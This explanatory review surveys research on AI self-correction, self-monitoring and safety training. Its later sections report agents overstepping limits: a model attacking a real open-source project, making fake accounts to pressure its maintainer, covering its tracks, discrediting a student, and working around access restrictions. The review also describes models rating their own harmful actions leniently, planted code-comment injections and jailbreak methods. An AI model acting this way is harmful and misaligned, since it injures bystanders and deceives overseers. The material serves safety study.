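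The same study looked at how often models change approach unprompted. Across more than a million responses, mostly from small models, only 6.31% contained an explicit change of approach, and these responses were usually less accurate. Qwen2.5-7B got 28.2% of them right, against 66.1% of the others. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. (The paper's figures for DeepSeek-R1 conflict, with changes of approach in about 5% of responses in one place and at most 0.25% in another.)

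Models may simply change approach more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared answers to the same maths problem, the gap for the 1.5B model shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing approach does harm, since a model may change approach because its attempt has already gone wrong. But it means a "Wait" in a response is poor evidence that the model has fixed an error.

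Training data may explain why models rarely write words like "Wait" and "However" after their own mistakes. Tsui counted these and similar words in public training sets. In five ordinary instruction sets, the median example had none. In two large sets of reasoning traces (recorded chains of thought), the medians were 30 and 170. The lack of these words in the instruction sets resembles the lack of recovery examples in safety training.

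To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces. The blind spot fell by 76.0%, including on maths, although more than 98% of the traces came from other subjects. On GSM8K, recovery from the model's own mistakes rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while recovery from the user's mistakes fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The blind spot depends on the ratio of these two rates, so the fall in the second accounts for part of the drop. Without that fall, the blind spot would still have gone from 97% to 44%, rather than to 35%, so the training clearly worked.

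Reasoning models have a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. The clearest comparison comes from Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without reasoning. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89.4% of the mistakes in its own turn, compared with 4.5% with reasoning off, averaged over the three parts of the benchmark. The 64.5% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to models that reason before they answer.

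### A direction for conversational role

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each mistake, Tsui recorded the hidden state at its last token, first with the mistake in the user's message and then with it in the model's own turn. Subtracting the first state from the second and averaging over all the mistakes gives a vector, the conversational-role direction.

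Tsui then subtracted this vector from the hidden state while the model processed a mistake in its own turn, which made the state more like the one for a user's mistake. At the strongest setting, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 1.9% to 31.4%, and Qwen's from 19.0% to 60.8%. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the internal representation of role causes part of the blind spot in these two models. It doesn't explain the whole blind spot, because both models still did much better on the user's mistakes (65.2% and 89.5%).

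The vector came from the GSM8K problems but also helped on the harder maths problems. On the trivial questions, it raised Llama's accuracy from 13.6% to 48.6% at a medium setting, but only to 27.3% at the strongest. Qwen already did well on these questions, so it had little room to improve.

"Wait" seems to work differently. It improved accuracy in both models but barely moved the hidden state along the conversational-role direction in either. So there are at least two ways to start a correction, and Tsui hasn't identified how "Wait" works.

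### Mistakes the models made themselves

Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made in their own responses and left uncorrected. When each model was shown its mistakes in a user's message, it fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question. Each sample had only 76 to 274 mistakes, so these percentages are imprecise.

The blind-spot formula is useless for these mistakes. Tsui selected them because the model had failed to correct them, so $A_{\text{own}}$ is always zero, and the blind spot is 100% for any model that fixes at least one of them when it appears in a user's message.

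The two measures also start from different sets of mistakes. The 64.5% figure is the share of a model's ability to fix mistakes for a user that disappears when the mistakes are in its own turn. Of the mistakes that a model made itself and left in place, it can fix 4.3% to 10.8% for a user. It probably made most of the others because it couldn't solve the problem, so showing it the mistake doesn't help. Inserted mistakes are mostly in questions that the model can answer. In line with this, when Tsui left out the two hardest sources of maths problems, the share of their own mistakes that models could fix for a user rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

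Tsui treats the lower figures as a minimum for how many mistakes the models could have caught, and describes the 64.5% as a property of the controlled design rather than an estimate for deployment. Even the minimum may be slightly too high, because a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by luck. The sample also leaves out any mistakes the models corrected while writing, so it can't be used to measure how often they correct themselves overall.

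Neither figure applies to policy violations. Probes of hidden states show that a model can often recognise harmful text, so violations may resemble the inserted mistakes in that the model can recognise them but may fail to use that ability. But a real violation is text the model generated itself, and models process such text differently from inserted text.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides evidence for this difference. It reports the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is low when a model gives most of the probability to a few tokens and high when it spreads the probability widely. In chat models, entropy was three to four times lower after the model's own text than after text from elsewhere. This effect was almost absent in models with about two billion parameters and grew with model size. If a model is less certain how to continue someone else's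 text, it may also be more likely to abandon it. Tests with inserted mistakes could then overstate how often models correct their own, though nobody has measured this directly.

Some models can also tell when someone has inserted text into their turn. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models for simple preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and then inserted text arguing for the option the model didn't usually choose. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether its earlier text was its own, it identified the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the insertion method, and never denied writing text that was its own. It also often returned to its usual preference when it didn't identify the insertion. So a model that abandons an inserted mistake may be reacting to text that doesn't fit its usual answers, and might not correct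 a similar mistake of its own.

### A proposed theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They start from the idea that a small disturbance in the hidden state can grow or fade as generation continues. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, the Jacobian $J_t$ describes how a small change in one state affects the next. Multiplying the Jacobians gives the effect over $T$ steps:

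$$F_T = J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_2 \, J_1$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $F_T$. If $F_T$ acts on a disturbance again and again, the disturbance eventually fades when $\rho$ is below 1 and can grow when it is above 1. The paper's central theorem is that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$. In that case, the argument goes, the error shapes the model's later predictions so strongly that the model can't detect it. A second theorem concerns words like "Wait". If $\kappa$ is the relative size of the change that the word makes to the hidden state, it should trigger a correction when

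$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

Both theorems assume that the Jacobians are bounded, that each hidden state equals the previous one plus a differentiable update, and that the largest eigenvalue of $F_T$ occurs only once. A fourth assumption, which limits the size of each training update, supports a separate result about reinforcement learning.

The theory has serious problems. It requires a model's state at each token to be its state at the previous token plus an update. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, that form holds from one layer to the next, not from one token to the next. The proof also depends on treating a user's mistake as fixed tokens and the model's own mistake as a disturbance in its hidden state, but in Tsui's experiment the model read both as fixed tokens.

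The result about "Wait" is also unsound. When $\rho$ is 1 or more, the range where the blind spot supposedly exists, the threshold is zero or negative, so almost any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in that range. To reproduce Tsui's 89.3%, they set $\rho$ to 0.95, although their own estimates for the two text models with a large blind spot are 1.22 and 1.31. At 0.95, their central theorem predicts no blind spot. In the proof, they also derive that $\kappa$ must be below the threshold but then conclude that it must be above it.

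They report that $\rho$ was above 1 in the two ordinary text models and below 1 in two reasoning models with much smaller blind spots. This difference might be worth testing on more models, but the theory doesn't explain it.

### Recovering from a forced change of topic

In Tsui's experiments, the mistake came from outside the model. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) had models generate the faulty text themselves, but interfered with their hidden states to cause it. They asked 38 "explain how" questions while pushing the model towards an unrelated topic. They found a feature for that topic with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. They then added the feature's vector to the hidden state at every token, a technique called activation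 steering. Weak steering had little effect and strong steering produced gibberish, so they set the strength at which first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probabilities while they boosted a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The steering was still active, and the new answer included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

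Llama-3.3-70B restarted like this in 7.4% of responses. In about half of these, the last attempt scored higher than the first, so it recovered in 3.8% of all responses. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models each recovered in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 responses without steering included a restart.

The 3.8% could overstate recovery, because even a small increase in score counted as an improvement. It could also understate recovery, because the judge looked only for explicit restarts and missed responses that drifted back to the topic without comment. The experiment included only one large model, so it can't show whether size made the difference.

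A restart might mean that the model detected the interference in its hidden states, or only that it read its own off-topic text. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues took the beginnings of responses in which the model had recovered and gave them as prefills to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the prefill, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In a matched comparison with steering on, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and improved about half the time. Reading the text alone can therefore trigger a restart. But the unsteered model still didn't explicitly restart in at least 86% of cases, even though the text was chosen because it had led to a restart before.

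After a restart, the model still had to stay on topic while the steering continued. New on-topic text could help simply by giving the model something consistent to continue. The researchers compared three versions of 447 recoveries, all under steering. The continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no prefill, 30.4 with an on-topic prefill as long as the model's corrected text, and 54.5 with the corrected text itself. So having on-topic text to continue explains only about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism that resists the steering.

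The team looked for such a mechanism by identifying 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers, and setting them to zero. In a separate experiment, they told the model, without changing its features, to stop and return to the topic if it noticed it was going off topic.

| Llama-3.3-70B under steering | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
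| 26 features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Instruction to monitor itself | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing random features with similar activity didn't reduce recoveries (4.2%), and removing the 26 features also reduced recoveries on new questions. These features therefore contribute to restarts, but they don't simply detect off-topic text. About half were more active when the text was on topic, and removing either half reduced recoveries.

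The instruction had a much larger effect and would be easy to use in practice. It made the model restart more than four times as often, and about half of the restarts still improved the answer. The instruction may have led the model to check its text more closely, or just made phrases like "wait" more likely. Unsteered responses had no restarts, but they were tested without the instruction, so they don't show how many good answers it would interrupt.

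Training had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fine-tuned it on synthetic answers that began off topic, acknowledged the mistake and then answered properly. They trained it only on the correction, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. The more of these examples they included, the more often the model restarted under steering, so total recoveries rose. The share of restarts that improved the answer didn't change.

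Tsui's training seems more successful, since the same base model reached the correct answer far more often after an inserted mistake. But the tests differ, because an inserted mistake is over once the model starts to correct it, while steering continues to disturb every token of the correction. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this may limit the quality of corrected answers, and that training with the steering on might help. They haven't tested steering towards harmful content.

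### Detecting a change before it reaches the text

A model might also detect something unusual in its hidden states before any of it appears in the response. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by adding the vector for a concept, such as "dust", to the hidden states of Claude models. He told the models this might happen and asked whether they detected an injected thought. To succeed, a model had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own text.

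At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without one. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injected thoughts, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected one. The model sometimes reacted only after writing the injected word, as when it described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters wait, that's odd". Lindsey doesn't count this as introspection, because the model could have read the word in its own output. A late reaction could still help catch a violation if the text hasn't reached the user.

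In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, then prefilled its response with an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant the word if Lindsey had added the vector for "bread" to its hidden states before the prefill. The model apparently compares the text in its response with what it had been about to write. This could help it recognize that it didn't write a harmful prefill, but would be much less useful against a violation it produced itself, because that text would match what it had been about to write.

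## How models judge actions they have just taken

An operator can ask a model to judge what it has written, instead of waiting for it to interrupt itself. In *LLM Self Defense*, an early version of this approach, Phute and colleagues (2023) put a finished response into a new prompt and asked a language model whether the text was harmful. This could be the same model that had written the response. The models often answered correctly, so a model can recognise harmful text that it has just written.

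Research from 2026 suggests that models judge an action more leniently when asked about it in the same conversation, right after taking it, than when asked in a new prompt. It also suggests that they don't always stop even when they judge correctly. Asking in the same conversation is often simpler, and developers do it with agents, which are models that act through software tools, for example by editing code or sending email. A coding agent may review its own change before anyone merges it.

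### The same action in three places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the correctness or risk of actions, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10. They compared three formats:

- **Fresh context:** the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- **Next turn:** the action stands in the assistant's previous message, and the user then asks for a rating.
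- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it within one response.

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action more favourably in either of the last two formats than in a fresh context.

One task used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. A model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and rated how likely it was to be correct, and the benchmark's tests then showed whether it worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $r^{+}$ is the rating of a randomly chosen working patch and $r^{-}$ that of a randomly chosen failing one, then

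$$\text{AUROC} = P(r^{+} > r^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r^{+} = r^{-})$$

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Random ratings would score about 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context but fell to 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn.

Adding two points to every rating would not change the AUROC, because the patches would stay in the same order. The drop therefore means that the bias raised ratings more for failing patches, which the operator most needed the model to object to, than for working ones.

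The second coding task concerned security. The researchers planted comments in the code that instructed the model to do something unsafe, and kept only the patches in which it had obeyed and introduced a vulnerability. They then asked the model whether each patch should be approved. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared in the model's own turn. Because the set contained no safe patches, every approval was a mistake, but the result doesn't show whether the model had become worse at distinguishing safe code from unsafe code or just more lenient about all code. Either way, an operator who relied on its approval would let more vulnerable code through.

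In a simulation where an assistant handles company email and can leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context but 0 after committing it. Large changes in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. In some of the computer-use tests, the researchers left out cases where models denied having taken the harmful action or chose a safer one. The models may have objected most strongly in these cases, so the remaining ratings could overstate the bias.

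### Stated authorship and longer reasoning

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models rate insecure patches as less risky when told that they wrote them. They presented the patches in a fresh context and varied only whether they told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about authorship. For a given model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. Moving the patch into the model's own turn, without saying who wrote it, lowered the risk ratings much more.

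So the action's position in the conversation affects the rating more than a sentence about who wrote it. Tsui found a similar blind spot for inserted mistakes, although those models were continuing a response rather than answering a direct request for a rating. The effect also fits the tendency to stay consistent with earlier text, since a person who has just taken an action seldom calls it reckless in the next line. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to commitment bias in people, but they haven't identified the mechanism inside the models.

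Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more tokens to reason about insecure code didn't consistently reduce the bias, though in some cases the bias weakened as the reasoning grew longer. The researchers suggest that the extra text made the conversation less like one the model would have produced, because the software strips the original reasoning before the model gives its rating. This test covered one model on one task, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

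### Why tests on other models' text miss the bias

A developer testing a monitor would usually insert a fixed set of good and bad actions into the conversation. For most of these tasks, that test makes the format look safe. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, presented as if Sonnet had written them, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and next-turn formats. GPT-5 scored 0.89 and 0.92 on its own patches. The two cases differ in which model did the rating as well as in whether it had written the patches, but GPT-5 also scored 0.99 in a fresh context, so poor code-reviewing skill can't explain its lower scores.

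Khullar and colleagues also had many pairs of models rate each other's patches. Models inflated their ratings mostly when rating their own work. They can apparently detect something in the text itself, which fits the earlier finding that some models can tell when someone has inserted text into their turn.

Seven of the ten models rated essays they hadn't written as more harmful, on average, when the conversation attributed the essays to them. Gemma 3 27B rated them 2.42 points more harmful, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rated them 0.74 points less harmful. The paper's text describes self-favouring shifts as more common on these essays, which seems inconsistent with its own ranking of the models. A developer who ran only this test might conclude that most models rate their own work too harshly.

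The pattern has exceptions. In 200 computer-use scenarios, including scam emails and malware warnings, ratings shifted noticeably even though the tested models had generated none of the actions. Off-policy tests can therefore reveal some of the bias, but a good result on one is weak evidence of how a model will rate its own actions, which only an on-policy test can determine.

An operator can remedy this problem by copying the action and the relevant part of the conversation into a new context and asking the same model there, much as Phute and colleagues did. This takes a little more computing than a follow-up question, which can reuse the stored results of processing the conversation. The new context must include enough of the conversation to judge the action, since forwarding a document may be harmless or a serious leak depending on who asked for it. The same problem could also affect methods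 that train a model to confess its violations afterwards, if they ask the question in the model's own conversation.

The size of the bias in real use remains unclear. The tasks were short, while real agents may work for hours and replace their earlier transcript with a summary when it grows too long. The study also had few cases of a model taking a seriously harmful action without researchers setting up the temptation.

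### Self-preference

A fresh context may not remove self-preference, a related bias in which a model comparing several answers favours its own. Khullar and colleagues cite two studies of this bias. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to its preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced the preference to familiarity. Models gave higher scores to text they found easy to predict, which their own text usually is.

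A test for self-preference compares at least two different answers, and a model might favour its own because it is better. A test for self-attribution bias keeps the action the same and changes only its place in the conversation, so quality and style can't explain the result. The two biases also need different remedies. Moving a text to a new conversation doesn't change its wording, so a model could still find it familiar and rate it too highly. If that happens, the operator needs a different model as the judge, and Khullar and colleagues cite evidence that even models from the same family may favour each other's text. On the coding task, though, GPT-5 scored 0.99 in a fresh context, so any such effect there must be small.

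### Stated rules and actual refusals

An internal check can fail because the model rates its own violation favourably. The model may also judge correctly when asked and then act against that judgement.

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, compared the safety rules that four models stated with what they did. For each of 45 categories of harm, Mittal asked the model when it would refuse, when it would comply and whether a fictional or professional framing would make a difference. Another step classified each answer:

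- An absolute rule allows no exceptions.
- A conditional rule names circumstances in which the model would comply.
- An adaptive rule also depends on how the user frames the request.
- An opaque answer is too vague to test, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't share that".

In separate conversations, each model then received 450 plainly harmful requests and 9,000 reworded versions of them, along with harmless requests that sounded harmful. The consistency score is the share of testable requests on which the model's behavior matched its stated rule.

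| Model | Categories with an absolute rule | Consistency score | Refusals, original requests | Refusals, reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

Llama's stated rule was to refuse every request in 36 of the 45 categories, but it refused only slightly more than half of the original requests and under a fifth of the reworded ones. DeepSeek's stated rule was never to help with religious proselytising, but it complied with every such request. The four models' stated rules were of the same type in only 5 categories.

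The scores are a weaker measure of self-knowledge than they appear. All three testable types of rule predict a refusal for the harmful requests, because those requests don't meet any of the conditions the models named. A model that refuses more therefore scores higher, almost regardless of what it said about itself. This may largely explain o4-mini's high score, which also excludes 13 categories in which its answer was opaque. Mittal used DeepSeek-V3.1 to classify the rules and the difficult responses, and described it as external to the tested models, although it is one of the four. The large gap for Llama and DeepSeek is probably real despite these problems, since a model that promises to refuse everything should refuse far more than they did.

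When a model states a rule, it is partly predicting its own behaviour, and models do this poorly even on harmless tasks. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading statement to a maths problem. GPT-5.5 then answered wrongly in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Both models predicted, when asked, that the statement would not change their answers. Training improved these predictions in three families of open-weight models, but the researchers found no consistent signs that the models had gained special access to their own decision processes.

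### An attack the model would have called harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a much more serious gap between judgement and action. It had given models a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

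Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without internet access to find out how much this belief mattered. They started with the kind of summary agents use to continue long tasks, covering the model's work just before it submitted the code. They added as many as 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the internet was real. Then they either let the model resume its task with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

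With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 samples, where "continued" includes attempting or preparing an attack as well as completing one. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. The explicit prohibition thus prevented most attacks after evidence of harm had prevented none, but operators can't write a prohibition for every harmful idea an agent might have.

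Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and at most a slight one in the others.

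These results don't necessarily mean that the models knowingly did harm. The answers and the attacks came from separate samples, and a question makes a model consider something it might not have raised itself. Explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model continued the attack, depending on the model, so in many runs the model may not have judged whether the attack was harmful. The same weakness appeared with "Wait", where models could often correct a mistake but didn't start to do so unprompted.

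At other times, the model did consider the question and reached a convenient answer. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the person must be part of the exercise because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files too. It also argued that a fair exercise would never require attacking a stranger, so the stranger must be simulated. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared, including less capable ones, so they attribute the arguments to motivated reasoning rather than a lack of ability.

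Asking Mythos 5 for a verdict would therefore probably not have prevented the July attack. Without added clarifications, it usually failed to recognise the harm when asked, even though the researchers had already removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary. Its judgement also got worse as it worked. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, and as the runs went on, the model became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated.

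To see how common such attacks are, the researchers tested eight models on 100 other simulated exercises, each with a stated target. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main explanation it gave in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
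| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be difficult, which is poor evidence of a working internal check. The newer Claude models more often gave a reason that would also apply to an easy attack. However, they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of samples. The improvement may therefore partly reflect better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate is also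 hard to interpret.

### The same evidence in and out of a run

Anthropic had found a similar pattern in September 2026, when it assessed four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each one, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic later showed individual tool results from that run to separate copies of the model, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to read the results as evidence of a real system.

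This is close to what Khullar and colleagues found with a fresh context, though this run was far longer than any in their study. The comparison is less clean because the original run contained statements that the exercise was a simulation, and removing the context removed those too. A copy that sees only one result lacks both the model's commitment to its plan and some of the model's legitimate reasons for its belief.

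The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm in its answers to follow-up questions after researchers told it that no outside observer would see them. An operator who asks for a verdict to block an action is an outside observer, so a test in which the answer has no consequences could overstate how well this kind of check works.

Two other models recognised a problem, but only one of them stopped. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica. When it later realised its error, it stopped its attack at once. This may have been luck, because the model continued attacking in most cases when Anthropic reran the transcript from earlier points. An internal check is also of little use if the model has no way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task.

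### Who noticed

Noticing a violation late is more harmful with an agent than with a chatbot. An operator can hold back a chatbot's harmful paragraph until a check has finished, but an agent's message may reach a stranger before anyone has reviewed the run.

In the AISI case, outsiders noticed first. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer about the code. The agent responded by trying to cover its tracks and discredit the student. The maintainer refused the code. According to AISI's August *Incident Report*, the unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise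 as it ran, but it has since added some, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

People discovered Anthropic's four incidents only afterwards:

| Model | How it judged the situation | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Called the internet simulated and continued | Anthropic, in a scan of old transcripts that it reported on 30 July 2026 |
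| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was in scope | Anthropic, in the same scan |
| Internal research model | Called the internet simulated, then realised its error and stopped | Anthropic, in the same scan |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abort, couldn't, and broke into outside systems | Anthropic, in August 2026, about seven months after the run |

The first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which Anthropic found while collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer. None of the four incidents was discovered through a report from the model itself, even when the model had stopped.

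Less severe cases occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases identified during the company's evaluations and its own use of Claude. In some, when data required a fee or an access token, Claude worked around the restriction instead of stopping. In others, it evaded the limits of its own web tool or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified by then. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency involved.

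## Training a model to discard a harmful start and begin again

Models often recognise harmful text but keep writing it, so several teams have tried to train them to stop. Qi and colleagues made an early attempt with recovery examples, in which a harmful opening is followed by a refusal. Later researchers built a large training set of such examples, and then gave the model a way to discard the opening.

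### Correcting the response in view of the user

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, first measured how often existing models change course after starting a harmful answer. They took 500 harmful requests with harmful answers, prefilled the first 10 to 80 tokens of each answer, and sampled 20 short continuations. GPT-4o judged whether each continuation changed course. Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed course 96.3% of the time, and Vicuna-7B, a model without specific safety training, 15.1%. Larger models were not reliably better, as the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 changed course 85.5% of the time and the 72-billion version 18.2%.

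The training data came from six ranked responses to each of 50,000 harmful requests. An immediate refusal ranked highest, followed by four responses that started harmfully and corrected themselves after roughly one, two, three or four fifths of the harmful answer. The complete harmful answer ranked last. Six responses make 15 pairs, which gave 750,000 training examples for direct preference optimisation (DPO). After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat corrected itself 83.5% of the time, up from 61.6%. The success rate of GCG, an automated search for text to append to a request, fell from 71.0% to 38.6%. The success rate of AutoDAN, which produces long prompts resembling hand-written jailbreaks, barely changed (54% before, 52% after).

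The harmful start stays in the response. In one published example, someone asks for a death threat, and the trained Qwen2 model writes "When writing a death threat," before stopping to refuse. That fragment contains nothing useful, but a model that corrects itself four fifths of the way through a set of instructions has already given most of them.

### The reset token

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to discard a harmful start and begin again. They gave the model a reset token, which it can generate at any point in a response. The software that serves the response then deletes everything up to and including that token. In their illustration, the model writes "Here is a vile letter", generates the reset token, and continues with "Sorry I cannot help with that." The user receives only the apology. The model still has the discarded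 text in its input while it writes the replacement, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

Because a reset can come at any token, the method protects the user only if the software holds back the whole response.

The researchers started from the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, because the released chat versions had already had heavy safety training. Their data contained 12,260 pairs of ordinary responses and 1,367 safety pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. (An even mix of the two kinds made the models much less helpful and hardly any safer.)

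The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. For each safety pair, the researchers cut the unsafe response at random points until a classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, judged the opening unsafe. This way, the examples wouldn't teach the model to reset before anything harmful had appeared. If $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the safe response, $y^-$ the unsafe one and $\oplus$ means "followed by", the loss for one example is

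$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta\big(\text{RESET} \oplus y^+ \mid x \oplus \text{prefix}(y^-)\big) - \log p_\theta\big(y^+ \mid x\big)$$

The first term trains the model to reset and answer safely after an unsafe opening. The second is ordinary training on safe responses. The unsafe opening appears only to the right of the bar, as input, so training never rewards the model for writing it.

The second stage used DPO with two kinds of pairs:

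| Draft so far | Preferred continuation | Rejected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Reset, then the safe response | The rest of the unsafe response |
| Safe | The rest of the safe response | Reset, then the unsafe response |

Both responses in a pair share the same opening, so its probability cancels out of the DPO comparison, and training affects only whether the model resets or continues.

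The rejected response in the second kind of pair resets needlessly but also ends in harmful text, so a model can satisfy the training by ending safely, whether or not it resets. No pair penalises resetting from one safe answer to another. Zhang and colleagues mention pairs that would, but didn't try them.

### Results on harmful requests

The researchers tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts from four public datasets. The baseline models went through the same training stages on the same data, but without resets. MT-Bench is a test of general helpfulness scored out of 10.

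| Model and training | Violations | Responses with a reset | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised baseline | 5.3% | – | 6.67 |
| Llama, supervised with resets | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6.82 |
| Llama, supervised and DPO baseline | 5.2% | – | 6.68 |
| Llama, supervised and DPO with resets | 1.5% | 49.9% | 7.12 |
| Gemma, supervised baseline | 10.6% | – | 5.05 |
| Gemma, supervised with resets | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.88 |
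| Gemma, supervised and DPO baseline | 10.8% | – | 5.20 |
| Gemma, supervised and DPO with resets | 6.1% | 60.6% | 4.96 |

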